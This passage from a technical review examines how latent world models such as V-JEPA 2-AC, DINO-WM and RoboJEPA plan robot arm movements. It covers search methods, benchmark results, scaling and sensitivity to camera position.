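| Time per plan | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Graphics card | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 | A6000 |
| Planning time for 18 actions | 4.8 minutes | 72 minutes | not applicable |

DINO-WM's 53 seconds aren't directly comparable, because its plans contain several actions and Zhou and colleagues used a different GPU. A better comparison is with the simulator that DINO-WM replaces. For soft materials such as the rope, the simulator takes about three seconds per step, so trying 1,000 single actions one after another would take about 50 minutes.

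Sixteen seconds per action is still slow for a robot. Each action in the training recordings covers a quarter of a second, so V-JEPA 2-AC plans for 64 times as long as a person took to make a similar movement. That delay is acceptable for moving a cup on a table, but too long for catching a rolling object. Assran and colleagues list several ways to reduce it: more computing hardware, fewer candidates or rounds, using gradients in the search, and a second network trained to suggest where the search should start.

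### The cap on action size

Assran and colleagues describe the cap on a single movement as an "L1-Ball of radius 0.075", with distances in metres, and give the largest possible movement as about 13 cm. These two statements don't fit together. In an L1 ball, the movements along the three axes add up to at most 7.5 cm, so the gripper could never travel more than 7.5 cm. A limit of 7.5 cm on each axis separately does give the stated maximum, because the longest movement is then the diagonal of a cube:

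$$\sqrt{7.5^2 + 7.5^2 + 7.5^2} = 7.5\sqrt{3} \approx 13 \text{ cm}$$

The planner therefore most likely caps movement along each axis separately, so a single action can move the gripper up to 7.5 cm along one axis but up to 13 cm along a diagonal. This cap also sets a minimum number of actions for a task. In a pick-and-place run, the planner has four actions for the first image, so the gripper can move at most 30 cm along any one axis before the planner switches to the next image.

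The cap exists because large actions are rare in the training data. A movement of 13 cm in a quarter of a second is about half a metre per second, which is fast for a person steering an arm by remote control. The predictor's output for such movements may therefore be wrong in either direction. The search makes these errors more harmful because it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost from thousands. If the predictor underestimates the cost of an extreme movement, the planner will choose that movement. The cap removes many such candidates from the search.

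Anyone rebuilding the planner from the paper has to fill in two details. Assran and colleagues state that the bell curves start with a variance of one, but they do not give the units. They also do not explain what the planner does with candidate movements that exceed the 7.5 cm cap. If the units are metres, as they are for the cap, the first candidates have a standard deviation of one metre, and only about 6% of them fall within the cap along a given axis. The planner could rescale, discard or clip the others. If it clips them, the first round consists mostly of full-length movements.

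The paper also doesn't specify whether the search tries changes in the gripper's orientation or only in its position and opening. The predictor accepts orientation changes, but if the search leaves orientation fixed, the planner can't turn the gripper to match a goal image.

### What the cost looks like around a good action

Whether any search can work depends on how the cost varies across candidate actions. Assran and colleagues mapped this for one reaching task, in which the gripper had to move 10 cm along the y axis to match the goal image. They ran the predictor on many combinations of x and y movements, with no vertical movement, and plotted the latent distance for each. Their code repository includes a notebook for computing a similar cost surface from a trajectory recorded in their laboratory.

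The resulting surface is smooth and locally convex, so it is shaped like a bowl around its lowest point. A slightly better action there always has a slightly lower cost, so even a simple search will find the bottom. The bowl shape wasn't guaranteed, since nobody trained the encoder to make distances between its embeddings correspond to distances on a table.

However, the true action was (0, −0.1), or 10 cm in the negative y direction, and the cost is lowest near (0, −0.05), which is the right direction but only about half the distance. The cap can't be the cause, because 5 cm is well inside it. The predictor may exaggerate the effect of movements, so that it predicts an embedding for a 5 cm movement that it should predict for a longer one. Assran and colleagues don't investigate this.

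Replanning makes an error of this kind fairly harmless. If each action covered half of the remaining distance, a gripper that started 10 cm from its target would be 5 cm away after one action, 2.5 cm after two and 1.25 cm after three. In the three reaching runs that Assran and colleagues plotted, the distance to the goal fell with every action and the gripper ended within 4 cm of its target. The error still means the arm needs extra actions, and each one takes another 16 seconds to plan.

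The surface covers only one task and two of the seven numbers in an action. A larger test of the same kind suggests that the surface's error was somewhat higher than usual. For each of several camera positions, the researchers recorded 200 random movements of about 5 cm and had the planner infer each one from the pictures before and after it. The average error was about 1.6 cm, roughly a third of the movement.

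The gripper also moved freely through the air in both tests. When it touches something, a small change in the action can have a large effect. For example, a finger slightly too far to the side misses the cup's rim. The cost surface may then have a sudden step or a flat stretch instead of the bowl shape seen in the reaching task. Finding a bowl shape in free space is not evidence against this.

### Why gradients often do worse

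The cross-entropy method discards useful information. Since the predictor is a neural network, a computer can calculate its gradient, which shows how the cost would change if each number in the plan were slightly larger or smaller. Gradient descent uses this to improve a plan step by step:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial a_t}$$

Gradient descent shifts every action $a_t$ in the plan slightly in the direction that lowers the cost $\mathcal{C}$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Each gradient calculation updates all the actions at once, whereas CEM has to try hundreds of random combinations. Gradient descent should be faster when the cost is smooth and bowl-shaped, as in the reaching task.

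It performed far worse in DINO-WM's experiments. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods by optimising a plan once and then carrying out the whole plan without observing the scene again. They also report how CEM performs with replanning, the setting they use in their main results.

| | Maze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no replanning | 22% | 28% | not reported |
| CEM, no replanning | 80% | 86% | 74% |
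| CEM with replanning | 98% | 90% | 96% |

CEM beat gradient descent by 58 percentage points in both environments where the paper reports results for the two methods. Adding replanning to CEM gained another 18 points in the maze and 22 in the wall environment, but only 4 on Push-T. The paper reports no result for gradient descent with replanning, which could have narrowed its gap with CEM.

Gradient descent probably fails partly because the cost has many local minima, and it settles in the first one it reaches. In Push-T, the pusher often starts some distance from the block, so a slight change in its path changes only where the pusher ends up, because it still doesn't touch the block. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about the block and moves the pusher toward its position in the goal image. Some of CEM's random candidates will hit the block, and if one pushes it the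 right way, the search can build on that candidate.

A more troublesome reason is that gradient descent can lower the predicted cost without finding a better plan. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Push-T by comparing H-JEPA, a hierarchical planner that uses gradients, with a network trained to propose plans directly and stay close to demonstrated behaviour. Gradient descent found plans with a much lower predicted cost, 16.9 compared with 73.7, but succeeded slightly less often, in 42% of trials compared with 48%. Its actions were also further from the demonstrated ones, with a mean squared difference of 4.23 compared with 1.25. The lower predicted cost probably came from errors in the predictor, because small, precise changes to an action can steer a neural network toward outputs that no real movement would produce.

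CEM can also exploit prediction errors, because it too picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and more candidates give it more chances to find an error. But its random samples are coarser than gradient descent's adjustments, and averaging the best candidates favours regions where many similar actions score well over a single action that scores well by accident.

Terver and colleagues repeated the 2024 comparison with a range of predictors and four search methods: CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size) and NGOpt (an automatic optimiser from the NeverGrad library that needs no gradients). CEM performed best on both simulated navigation and real robot data, which suggests that its lead over gradient descent in 2024 was not specific to DINO-WM's predictor or to the basic form of gradient descent. The NGOpt result is less conclusive because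 the researchers left it at its default settings.

### Newer gradient planners and learned proposals

The case for using gradients gets stronger as plans get longer. With a horizon of one, V-JEPA 2-AC searches over at most seven numbers, and 8,000 candidates cover that space well. A plan of ten such actions has up to seventy numbers, and random samples seldom get most of them right at once. *Dream-MPC* (2026) argues on these grounds that sampling is highly inefficient or even intractable in high-dimensional spaces, and it proposes a gradient-based planner instead. It also argues against using a network that outputs actions directly without any search, which is fast but often generalises poorly to situations outside its training.

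H-JEPA's planner uses gradients more thoroughly, but this takes a lot of computing time. Depending on the level of the hierarchy, it starts with 25 to 800 random plans and improves them over 30 to 90 steps. Starting with many plans lowers the risk that they all get stuck at the same poor solution. According to Li and colleagues, this optimisation takes about 97% of the running time on long tasks, and an episode can take more than 90 seconds on average on an H200, a data-centre graphics card.

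WARP-JEPA replaces most of this optimisation with learned proposals. It builds on H-JEPA, which has several predictors that work at different time scales. The top level plans a sequence of coarse movements toward the goal image, and each lower level plans two finer steps toward a subgoal set by the level above. WARP-JEPA leaves all encoders and predictors unchanged and trains a proposer network for each level, which outputs 32 candidate plans at the top level and 16 at each lower level. The frozen predictor estimates the result of every candidate, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost. The planner does not resample candidates, and it uses gradients only in a short search near the end of an episode.

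The training loss for a proposer with $K$ candidates addresses both of the problems with gradient descent:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{C}^{(k^\star)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{C}^{(k)} + \lambda \min_{k} \left\| \hat a^{(k)} - a^{\mathrm{gt}} \right\|^2$$

$\mathcal{C}^{(k)}$ is the predicted cost of candidate $k$, and $k^\star$ is the best candidate. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, training mostly improves the best candidate and lets the others differ. One candidate can then pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, which avoids the averaging problem that CEM has with a single bell curve. The last term pulls the candidate closest to the recorded actions, $a^{\mathrm{gt}}$, toward them, which keeps the proposals near movements in the predictor's training data. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05 at the top level and 1 at the lower levels.

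Li and colleagues tested the method with 30 H-JEPA models on Push-T, a four-room maze, a maze for a simulated walking robot and a cube task. Episodes ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster than with H-JEPA's gradient search on the three long tasks and about three times faster on the cube task. Success rose by up to 33.3 percentage points. On long plans, a proposer that generated the top-level movements one at a time, with the predictor estimating the result of each before the next was generated, beat one that generated them all at once by up to 8.8 points.

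Most of the speed comes from moving the search into training, so each proposer needs 30,000 training updates on recordings from the environment where it will work, and its proposals can only be as varied as those recordings allow. H-JEPA's encoders were trained together with its predictors, unlike the general-purpose encoders in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, so the experiments do not show how well proposals would work with a frozen general-purpose encoder. The speed-ups are measured against H-JEPA's slow gradient planner and would probably be smaller against CEM at a horizon of one.

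A milder version may be more practical for V-JEPA 2-AC. Assran and colleagues suggest training a network inside the world model's predictions and using its output only as the starting point of the search. A robot policy trained on demonstrations could fill the same role. CEM would then start near a plausible movement instead of at zero and could use fewer candidates. If the suggestion was poor, later rounds could still move away from it.

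## What these planners have achieved

V-JEPA 2-AC has moved real cups and boxes, while all the results in the DINO-WM paper come from simulation. Two later studies tested which design choices make such planners succeed and how much they improve with larger models.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories, with the same network weights and planning code in both. One low-resolution colour camera filmed each scene. The team chose the camera's position by hand but did not calibrate the camera, so the system had no measurements of where it stood relative to the arm.

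The researchers ran each task ten times in each laboratory, varying details such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose. The simplest task was to move the gripper to a given position. The others were to grasp a cup or a box, carry it to a new position without dropping it, or pick it up and put it down elsewhere. Octo, the comparison system in the table, is a robot model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

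| Task | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Average | 95% interval | Octo average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84–100% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 70% | 60% | 65% | 43–82% | 15% |
| Grasp box | 30% | 20% | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Carry cup | 90% | 60% | 75% | 53–89% | 15% |
| Carry box | 80% | 70% | 75% | 53–89% | 70% |
| Pick and place cup | 80% | 80% | 80% | 58–92% | 15% |
| Pick and place box | 80% | 50% | 65% | 43–82% | 10% |

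An average over 20 trials is a rough estimate. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the trials:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The robot grasped the cup in 13 of 20 trials, so the interval for its long-run success rate is 43% to 82%. It grasped the box less often, and the top of that interval is below 50%, so it probably fails at this task more than half the time.

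The two laboratories' success rates differ by 30 percentage points both for carrying the cup and for placing the box. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, so each gap amounts to three successes and could easily be due to chance.

### Subgoals and the box results

The planner received a single goal image for every task except pick-and-place. For pick-and-place, it used two subgoal images and then the final image, for four, ten and four steps respectively. This schedule was fixed, so the system didn't have to detect when it had finished a stage, and the planner moved on to the second image after four steps even if the gripper had missed the cup.

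The 80% success rate with the cup measures how well V-JEPA 2-AC carries out a plan whose subgoals people have already chosen. Assran and colleagues leave pick-and-place without subgoals to future work.

V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 65% of placing trials but grasped it in only 25% of grasping trials, although an arm normally has to grasp a box before placing it. If grasping had been equally hard in both tasks, the arm should have grasped the box in only about five of the 20 placing trials, yet it placed the box in 13. Fisher's exact test gives about a 2.5% chance of a gap at least this large if the two tasks had the same true success rate. This isn't conclusive, because the table allows many such comparisons, but chance is not a very good explanation.

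Assran and colleagues explain that the box is hard to grasp because the fingers have to open wide enough to fit around it, but they don't explain why placing it went better. The placing runs may have given the arm more chances, since an arm that missed the box in the first four steps might still have closed on it during the next ten. Placing may also have been scored more loosely, if a box in the right place counted as a success no matter how clumsily the arm got it there. In either case, the 25% would understate how often the arm can get hold of a box when it has more time.

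### How fair the comparisons were

Octo is a vision-language-action model, a network that outputs robot actions directly from camera images and a description of the task. The version in these trials took a goal image as the task description. Octo doesn't predict the results of its actions or search among candidate actions.

Octo had several advantages in this comparison. Its developers had trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on all of Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from only 23,000 Droid trajectories. Assran's team also tried Octo in two control modes, one that waited for each movement to finish and one that didn't, and reported the better result.

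Other choices may have lowered Octo's scores. During the extra training, its goal images came from at most 20 time steps after the current frame. That is about 1.3 seconds at Droid's usual control rate of 15 steps per second, so many goals in the robot trials were probably further away than any Octo had been trained on. The hand-picked camera position may also have suited V-JEPA 2-AC best. The comparison also left out π0, a newer imitation model that Physical Intelligence had already published by June 2025.

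V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed Octo at placing both objects, and at grasping and carrying the cup, by margins too large to be chance. At carrying the box, however, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 15 times and Octo 14. The trials are good evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC handled these objects better than this version of Octo, but weak evidence that planning beats imitation in general.

The comparison with Cosmos, the video generation model, took place only in Lab 2, with ten trials per task.

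| Task in Lab 2 | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick and place cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place box | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos had already been trained on 20 million hours of video when Assran and colleagues trained it further on Droid, using the Cosmos developers' published code. They changed three training settings to improve its performance. For example, they added more noise during training, because with less noise the model made poor use of the information in the current camera image.

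The main imbalance in the comparison is that the search with Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidate movements per round as the search with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos may have failed partly because too few movements were tested, rather than because its predictions were worse. Testing as many as with V-JEPA 2-AC would have taken about 40 minutes per action on the same graphics card, or 12 hours for one pick-and-place run. The comparison therefore supports the claim that V-JEPA 2-AC was the better tool for this job on this hardware, but it can't settle whether embeddings or video frames give more accurate predictions.

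### DINO-WM's results in 2024

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with IRIS, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, three world models designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward for doing well. IRIS turns each image into a list of discrete symbols and predicts the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. DreamerV3 represents images as sets of categories and normally also learns to predict rewards. TD-MPC2 doesn't reconstruct images and relies on the reward to shape its embeddings.

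Zhou and colleagues trained these models on the same recordings as DINO-WM, without rewards, and used them to plan toward goal images. The rope and particle columns again give Chamfer distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
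| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

DreamerV3 did as well as DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks, so a pretrained encoder wasn't necessary there. DINO-WM did far better on Push-T and clearly better on Reach. The Push-T goals were fairly close, since the researchers chose only ones the pusher could reach within 25 steps.

Zhou and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's zero scores to the missing reward, without which the model can hardly learn useful embeddings. The experiment therefore shows which model to choose when only recordings are available, but not how DINO-WM would compare with TD-MPC2 in the setting TD-MPC2 was designed for.

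The tests in unfamiliar settings were harder for every model.

| Model | Wall and door moved | New block shapes | Fewer particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 6% | 14% | 0.86 |
| DreamerV3 | 76% | 18% | 1.53 |
| DINO-WM | 82% | 34% | 0.63 |

IRIS struggled to find the moved door, but DreamerV3 was only six percentage points behind DINO-WM, even though Zhou and colleagues wrote that the other methods struggled. Every model failed in most trials with the new block shapes. According to Zhou and colleagues, four training shapes were too few to learn how an unfamiliar block would respond to a push. DINO-WM did best with the smaller pile of particles, perhaps because each patch still looked familiar even though the whole image did not. Its Chamfer distance was still more than twice as large as in the original particle task.

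### A controlled study of the design choices

The original papers compared complete systems, which makes it hard to tell which components mattered. In December 2025, Terver and colleagues started from a version of DINO-WM without arm-state input and changed one component at a time. They first chose the best search method for each environment, so that a poor search wouldn't hide the effect of a better predictor.

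The researchers reused the maze, wall and Push-T tasks and added two reaching tasks from Metaworld, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They also trained predictors on Droid and tested them on two tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator whose images were not in the training data. A final test used 16 recordings of a real Franka arm. The researchers gave the planner a starting image and a goal image from a recording and measured how closely its proposed actions matched the recorded ones, without running them on a robot. They converted the error into an "action score", which is higher for closer matches and is not a success rate.

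With encoders of equal size, the DINO family gave clearly better planning than V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, the encoder that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. Terver and colleagues suspect that DINO encoders are better at separating objects from their surroundings, so the embedding records more precisely where things are. DINOv3, a newer version, improved on DINOv2 only in RoboCasa and on the real recordings, which look more like photographs than the other environments do. The V-JEPA encoders received each frame as a two-frame clip of identical images, so the test made little use of their strength in recognising motion, though V-JEPA 2-AC makes little use of it either.

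Several findings concern the predictor:

- Predictors that received two frames did much better than those that received one. The best number was three in simulation and five for Droid.
- Training on two-step rollouts worked best in simulation, but six steps were best for Droid. V-JEPA 2-AC's training on Droid used only two.
- Letting the action adjust every layer of the predictor, a method called AdaLN, worked best on average. Its lead was small, and a simpler method won on the Metaworld tasks.

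Arm-state input helped consistently wherever the researchers could test it. In most failed Metaworld episodes, the arm reached the goal quickly and then swung back and forth around it, and position readings help with this kind of fine adjustment. The researchers left the input out for RoboCasa because the simulator's readings didn't match Droid's.

CEM performed best overall, but Adam, the gradient method, did best on the Metaworld tasks, where moving straight toward the goal usually works. NGOpt matched CEM on RoboCasa and the real recordings without any tuning. It is a reasonable choice for a new robot because CEM's results depend heavily on its starting distribution and on how many candidates it keeps.

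Larger models improved planning on the real recordings but not in the simple simulations, where they sometimes did worse. Terver and colleagues suggest that a larger embedding can make nearby states harder to distinguish during the search. A team that tunes its design on mazes and Push-T could easily conclude that a small model is enough.

The researchers then combined the best choices into new models. The table compares these models with both earlier systems, and the ± figures are the spread reported with each average.

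| Test | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6% ± 3.4 | not tested | 83.9% ± 2.3 |
| Wall | 64.1% ± 4.6 | not tested | 78.8% ± 3.9 |
| Push-T | 66.0% ± 4.7 | not tested | 70.2% ± 2.8 |
| Metaworld reach | 44.8% ± 8.9 | not tested | 58.2% ± 9.3 |
| Metaworld reach past a wall | 35.1% ± 9.4 | not tested | 41.6% ± 10.0 |
| RoboCasa reach | 19.1% ± 13.4 | 16.2% ± 8.3 | 25.4% ± 16.6 |
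| RoboCasa place | 21.7% ± 7.2 | 33.1% ± 7.2 | 30.7% ± 8.0 |
| Action score on real recordings | 39.4 ± 2.1 | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 48.2 ± 1.8 |

The new models beat DINO-WM in every test, but their lead is much larger than the spread of the results only on the wall task and the real recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC was slightly better than the new model at placing objects in RoboCasa, by less than the spread of either result. The abstract's claim that the new model outperforms both systems therefore holds for most of the tests but is somewhat too strong.

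DINO-WM also did much worse on the maze, wall and Push-T tasks than in 2024, when it reached at least 90% on each. Stricter measurement may be part of the reason. Success varied considerably from one pass through the training data to the next, so Terver and colleagues averaged over the last ten passes and three separately trained models, with 96 episodes each time. Other details of the setup may have differed too. Still, a user who trains DINO-WM once probably can't count on matching the 2024 figures.

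V-JEPA 2-AC succeeds in 16% of reaching trials in the RoboCasa simulator, compared with 100% on real arms. The two reaching tasks may not be equally strict, and the simulated kitchens look different from the rooms in Droid. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the 100% as a general ability to reach any position in any scene.

### RoboJEPA and the effect of scale

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applied the basic approach of V-JEPA 2-AC at a much larger scale. The team combined 23 public data sets from 12 kinds of robot, including two-armed machines and humanoids. Together they contain 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times the footage used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. The team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder.

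The team had started with the V-JEPA 2 encoder, but predictors trained on it often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data sometimes made training unstable. In published tests, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 recognise actions and objects about equally well, but V-JEPA 2.1 scores 47.9 at outlining objects, compared with 24.4 for V-JEPA 2, and has less than half the error at estimating depth. Zholus and colleagues suspect that large predictors most need this precise local information. Their explanation fits the DINO encoders' lead in the December 2025 study. Neither result proves it, and the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder is also twice as large.

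To measure the effect of scale, the researchers had each model predict nine steps ahead in scenes absent from its training data. They compared the predicted embeddings with the real ones and fitted a curve to the lowest error at each level of computation:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

$L$ is the prediction error and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the shape of the curve. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then tested it on the models with 4 and 8 billion. Its predictions of their errors were off by 0.0006 on Droid and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, about a third as much as those of an ordinary power law.

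Further increases in computation look less promising. On Droid, the curve gives an error of roughly 0.29 at $10^{20}$ operations and 0.23 at $10^{22}$, with a floor $E$ of about 0.22, so a hundredfold increase in computation removed most of the error that this recipe could remove. Training on sharper images and on ten-step rather than two-step rollouts lowered the floor. Beyond that, the researchers expect progress to depend more on new and varied recordings than on larger models.

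Better predictions also led to better planning in RoboCasa, and some abilities required more compute than others. Models could move the gripper to a target after about $10^{20}$ operations, and could do so while holding an object after about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Going around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$. No model succeeded at pushing an object until about $10^{22}$, and that test counted any movement of the object toward its target as a success.

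Zholus and colleagues then tested the models on a real Franka arm with one camera beside the arm and one on its wrist. The planner looked five steps ahead and received only the final goal image, without subgoals. To make that image, a person placed the object in the gripper's grasping position while the robot ran through a set movement. People scored each episode. In "object lift", the arm had to hold the object in the air until the end. Pick-and-place counted as a success if the object ended up in the right spot, even if the arm dropped it on the way.

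| Model | Grasp | Object lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST, text instruction | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5, text instruction | 5% | 0% | 53% |

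Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. The researchers observed that small models approached objects smoothly but controlled the gripper poorly and often opened it by accident, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. The trend is much weaker for pick-and-place. The largest model succeeded 27% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 14–44%, which includes the smallest model's 17% success rate.

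The number of trials is also uncertain. The stated protocol is 30 episodes per task for each RoboJEPA model and 50 for each π model. But no whole number of successes in 30 episodes gives a rate of 2%, 8% or 24%, and all the object-lift rates for RoboJEPA would fit 50 episodes. Similarly, a rate of 53% is possible with 30 episodes but not with 50. These discrepancies affect the precision of each figure but not the overall pattern.

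RoboJEPA scored 27% at pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC scored 80% with the cup and 65% with the box. Only V-JEPA 2-AC had subgoals, but the objects, laboratories and scoring may also have differed. The gap suggests that subgoals contributed a good deal to V-JEPA 2-AC's 2025 results, but measuring how much would require testing one model with and without them.

The comparison with π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models from the π0 family, is similarly loose. Both had extra training on Droid and received written instructions, while RoboJEPA received a picture of the exact result. Zholus and colleagues suggest that the π models failed at lifting because Droid consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and the word "lift" seldom appears in it. On pick-and-place, which both had been trained on extensively, the π models did better than any RoboJEPA model.

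Neither follow-up study is an independent replication of V-JEPA 2-AC. Of the V-JEPA 2 team, Adrien Bardes and Yann LeCun also worked on the December 2025 study by Terver and colleagues, and Mahmoud Assran and Nicolas Ballas also worked on RoboJEPA. Neither team repeated the original trials with the cup and the box. Terver and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in a simulator and on recordings, and RoboJEPA's robot trials used new models, an extra camera and different rules for success.

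## Sensitivity to camera position

V-JEPA 2-AC's success on real arms depended on a well-placed camera. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand, then left the camera in the best one throughout all tasks. They did this because the predictor can get directions wrong. A movement that it predicts will take the gripper straight to a cup may take the real gripper past it.

### Why the predictor confuses directions

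Each action describes a movement in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. If an action moves the gripper 5 cm to the robot's left, a camera behind the robot films it moving left, a camera across the table films it moving right, and a camera at the robot's left side films it coming closer. The predictor therefore needs the angle between the camera and the base to predict the next embedding.

V-JEPA 2-AC has no input for this angle. It has to infer the angle from one image from an uncalibrated camera, the gripper's state and the action. A view of the robot's base would help, but the base is often outside the picture. Assran and colleagues point out that the problem is then not well defined, which causes errors in the predictions. The gripper can also help, since the predictor receives the gripper's orientation relative to the base and the image shows its orientation relative to the camera.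 But a two-fingered gripper looks much the same after half a turn, and it fills only a few image patches.

The training footage also did little to make the predictor learn the camera angle precisely. It came only from Droid's left camera, so predictions based on a typical left-hand view would usually be about right. The researchers found that training on both the left and right cameras, without giving the predictor the camera's position, made performance worse. If two cameras face each other across a table, the same action moves the gripper in opposite directions in their images, so a predictor that can't distinguish the two views can't predict both correctly.

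The camera stays in one place in each of DINO-WM's simulated environments, so its 2024 results provide little evidence of how well it would work if the camera were placed elsewhere.

### The camera experiment

Assran and colleagues measured sensitivity to camera position by moving the camera around the table. They give its position as a clockwise angle around the table's centre, with 0 degrees at the robot's base and 90 degrees to the left of the base. They tested positions between about 35 and 85 degrees because the training footage shows the robot from that side.

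At each position, they recorded a 201-step trajectory of random movements in the horizontal plane, which gives 200 pairs of neighbouring frames. For each pair, they used the second frame as the goal image and searched for the single action with the lowest latent distance. With a perfect model, the search would return the movement the arm actually made.

The researchers then looked for a pattern in the errors by fitting a matrix that turns the inferred movements into the real ones:

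$$W^\star = \underset{W}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \| A W - B \|_2$$

$A$ contains the 200 inferred movements, one per row, each with an x and a y component. $B$ contains the real movements in the same format, and $W$ is a 2-by-2 matrix. $W^\star$ would be the identity matrix if the inferred movements were correct, and a rotation matrix if they were all rotated from the real ones by the same angle.

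The fitted matrices were fairly close to rotations. Their condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction, was about 1.5, whereas a pure rotation has a condition number of 1. To find the angle, the researchers split each matrix into rotations and a stretch, then dropped the stretch:

$$W^\star = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \overline{W}^\star = U V^\top = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}$$

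Here $\Sigma$ is the stretch, and $\theta$ is the rotation error at that camera position.

This rotation error changed almost linearly with the camera's position. It would stay at zero if the model located the camera correctly, and would change by one degree for every degree the camera moved if the model always assumed the same position. The steady change therefore means that V-JEPA 2-AC corrects for the camera's position only partly, if at all. It may also explain why choosing a position by hand worked, since a few attempts should show which way to move the camera.

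The inferred movements were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for real movements of about 5 cm. Rotating a movement of length $d$ by $\theta$ displaces its end by $2d\sin(\theta/2)$, so a rotation error of 18 degrees would be enough to cause this. However, the paper gives 1.6 cm for all camera positions, while the rotation error varied along the arc. If the total error really was similar everywhere, rotation can't be the only cause. Some of the error probably came from movements of the wrong length, as in the cost surface for the reaching task.

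The experiment covers a 50-degree arc on one side of the table and only horizontal movements. It doesn't vary the camera's height, tilt or distance. Assran and colleagues warn that large rotation errors can lower task success, but did not repeat the grasping and placing trials at different camera positions. It is therefore unknown how quickly success falls as the camera moves away from a good position.

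### Why reaching survives and grasping suffers

Suppose that the inferred axes are off by an angle $\theta$. The planner chooses a movement that leads straight to the goal according to the predictor, but the real gripper sets off at an angle $\theta$ to that line. If the goal is at distance $D$ and the step has length $d$, the new distance is

$$D' = \sqrt{D^2 + d^2 - 2Dd\cos\theta} \;\approx\; D - d\cos\theta$$

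The approximation holds when the step is much shorter than the distance to the goal. The step then brings the gripper closer by about $d\cos\theta$ and moves it sideways by $d\sin\theta$.

The table shows both effects for a 5 cm step. The last column uses the exact formula for a gripper that starts 10 cm from the goal. Each action is half as long as the remaining distance, and the robot replans after every action.

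| Rotation error | Progress from a 5 cm step, $d\cos\theta$ | Sideways movement, $d\sin\theta$ | Distance left after three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0 cm | 0 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 20° | 4.7 cm | 1.7 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 45° | 3.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 80° | 0.9 cm | 4.9 cm | 11.2 cm |

With an error of 20 degrees, the gripper arrives almost as quickly as with no error. With 45 degrees it still arrives, but on a curved path that takes more actions. Replanning keeps the sideways movements from adding up. With an error of $\theta$, a step of length $d$ brings the gripper closer to a goal at distance $D$ only if $d < 2D\cos\theta$. At 80 degrees, the step must be shorter than about a third of the remaining distance, so very short steps would still make slow progress, but steps of half the remaining distance take the gripper further away. Beyond 90 degrees, no step length helps.

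The real reaching trials are consistent with this. Each action moved the gripper closer to the goal, but by less than it could have, which Assran and colleagues attribute to rotation errors. The gripper still ended less than 4 cm from the goal, which can be close enough for reaching.

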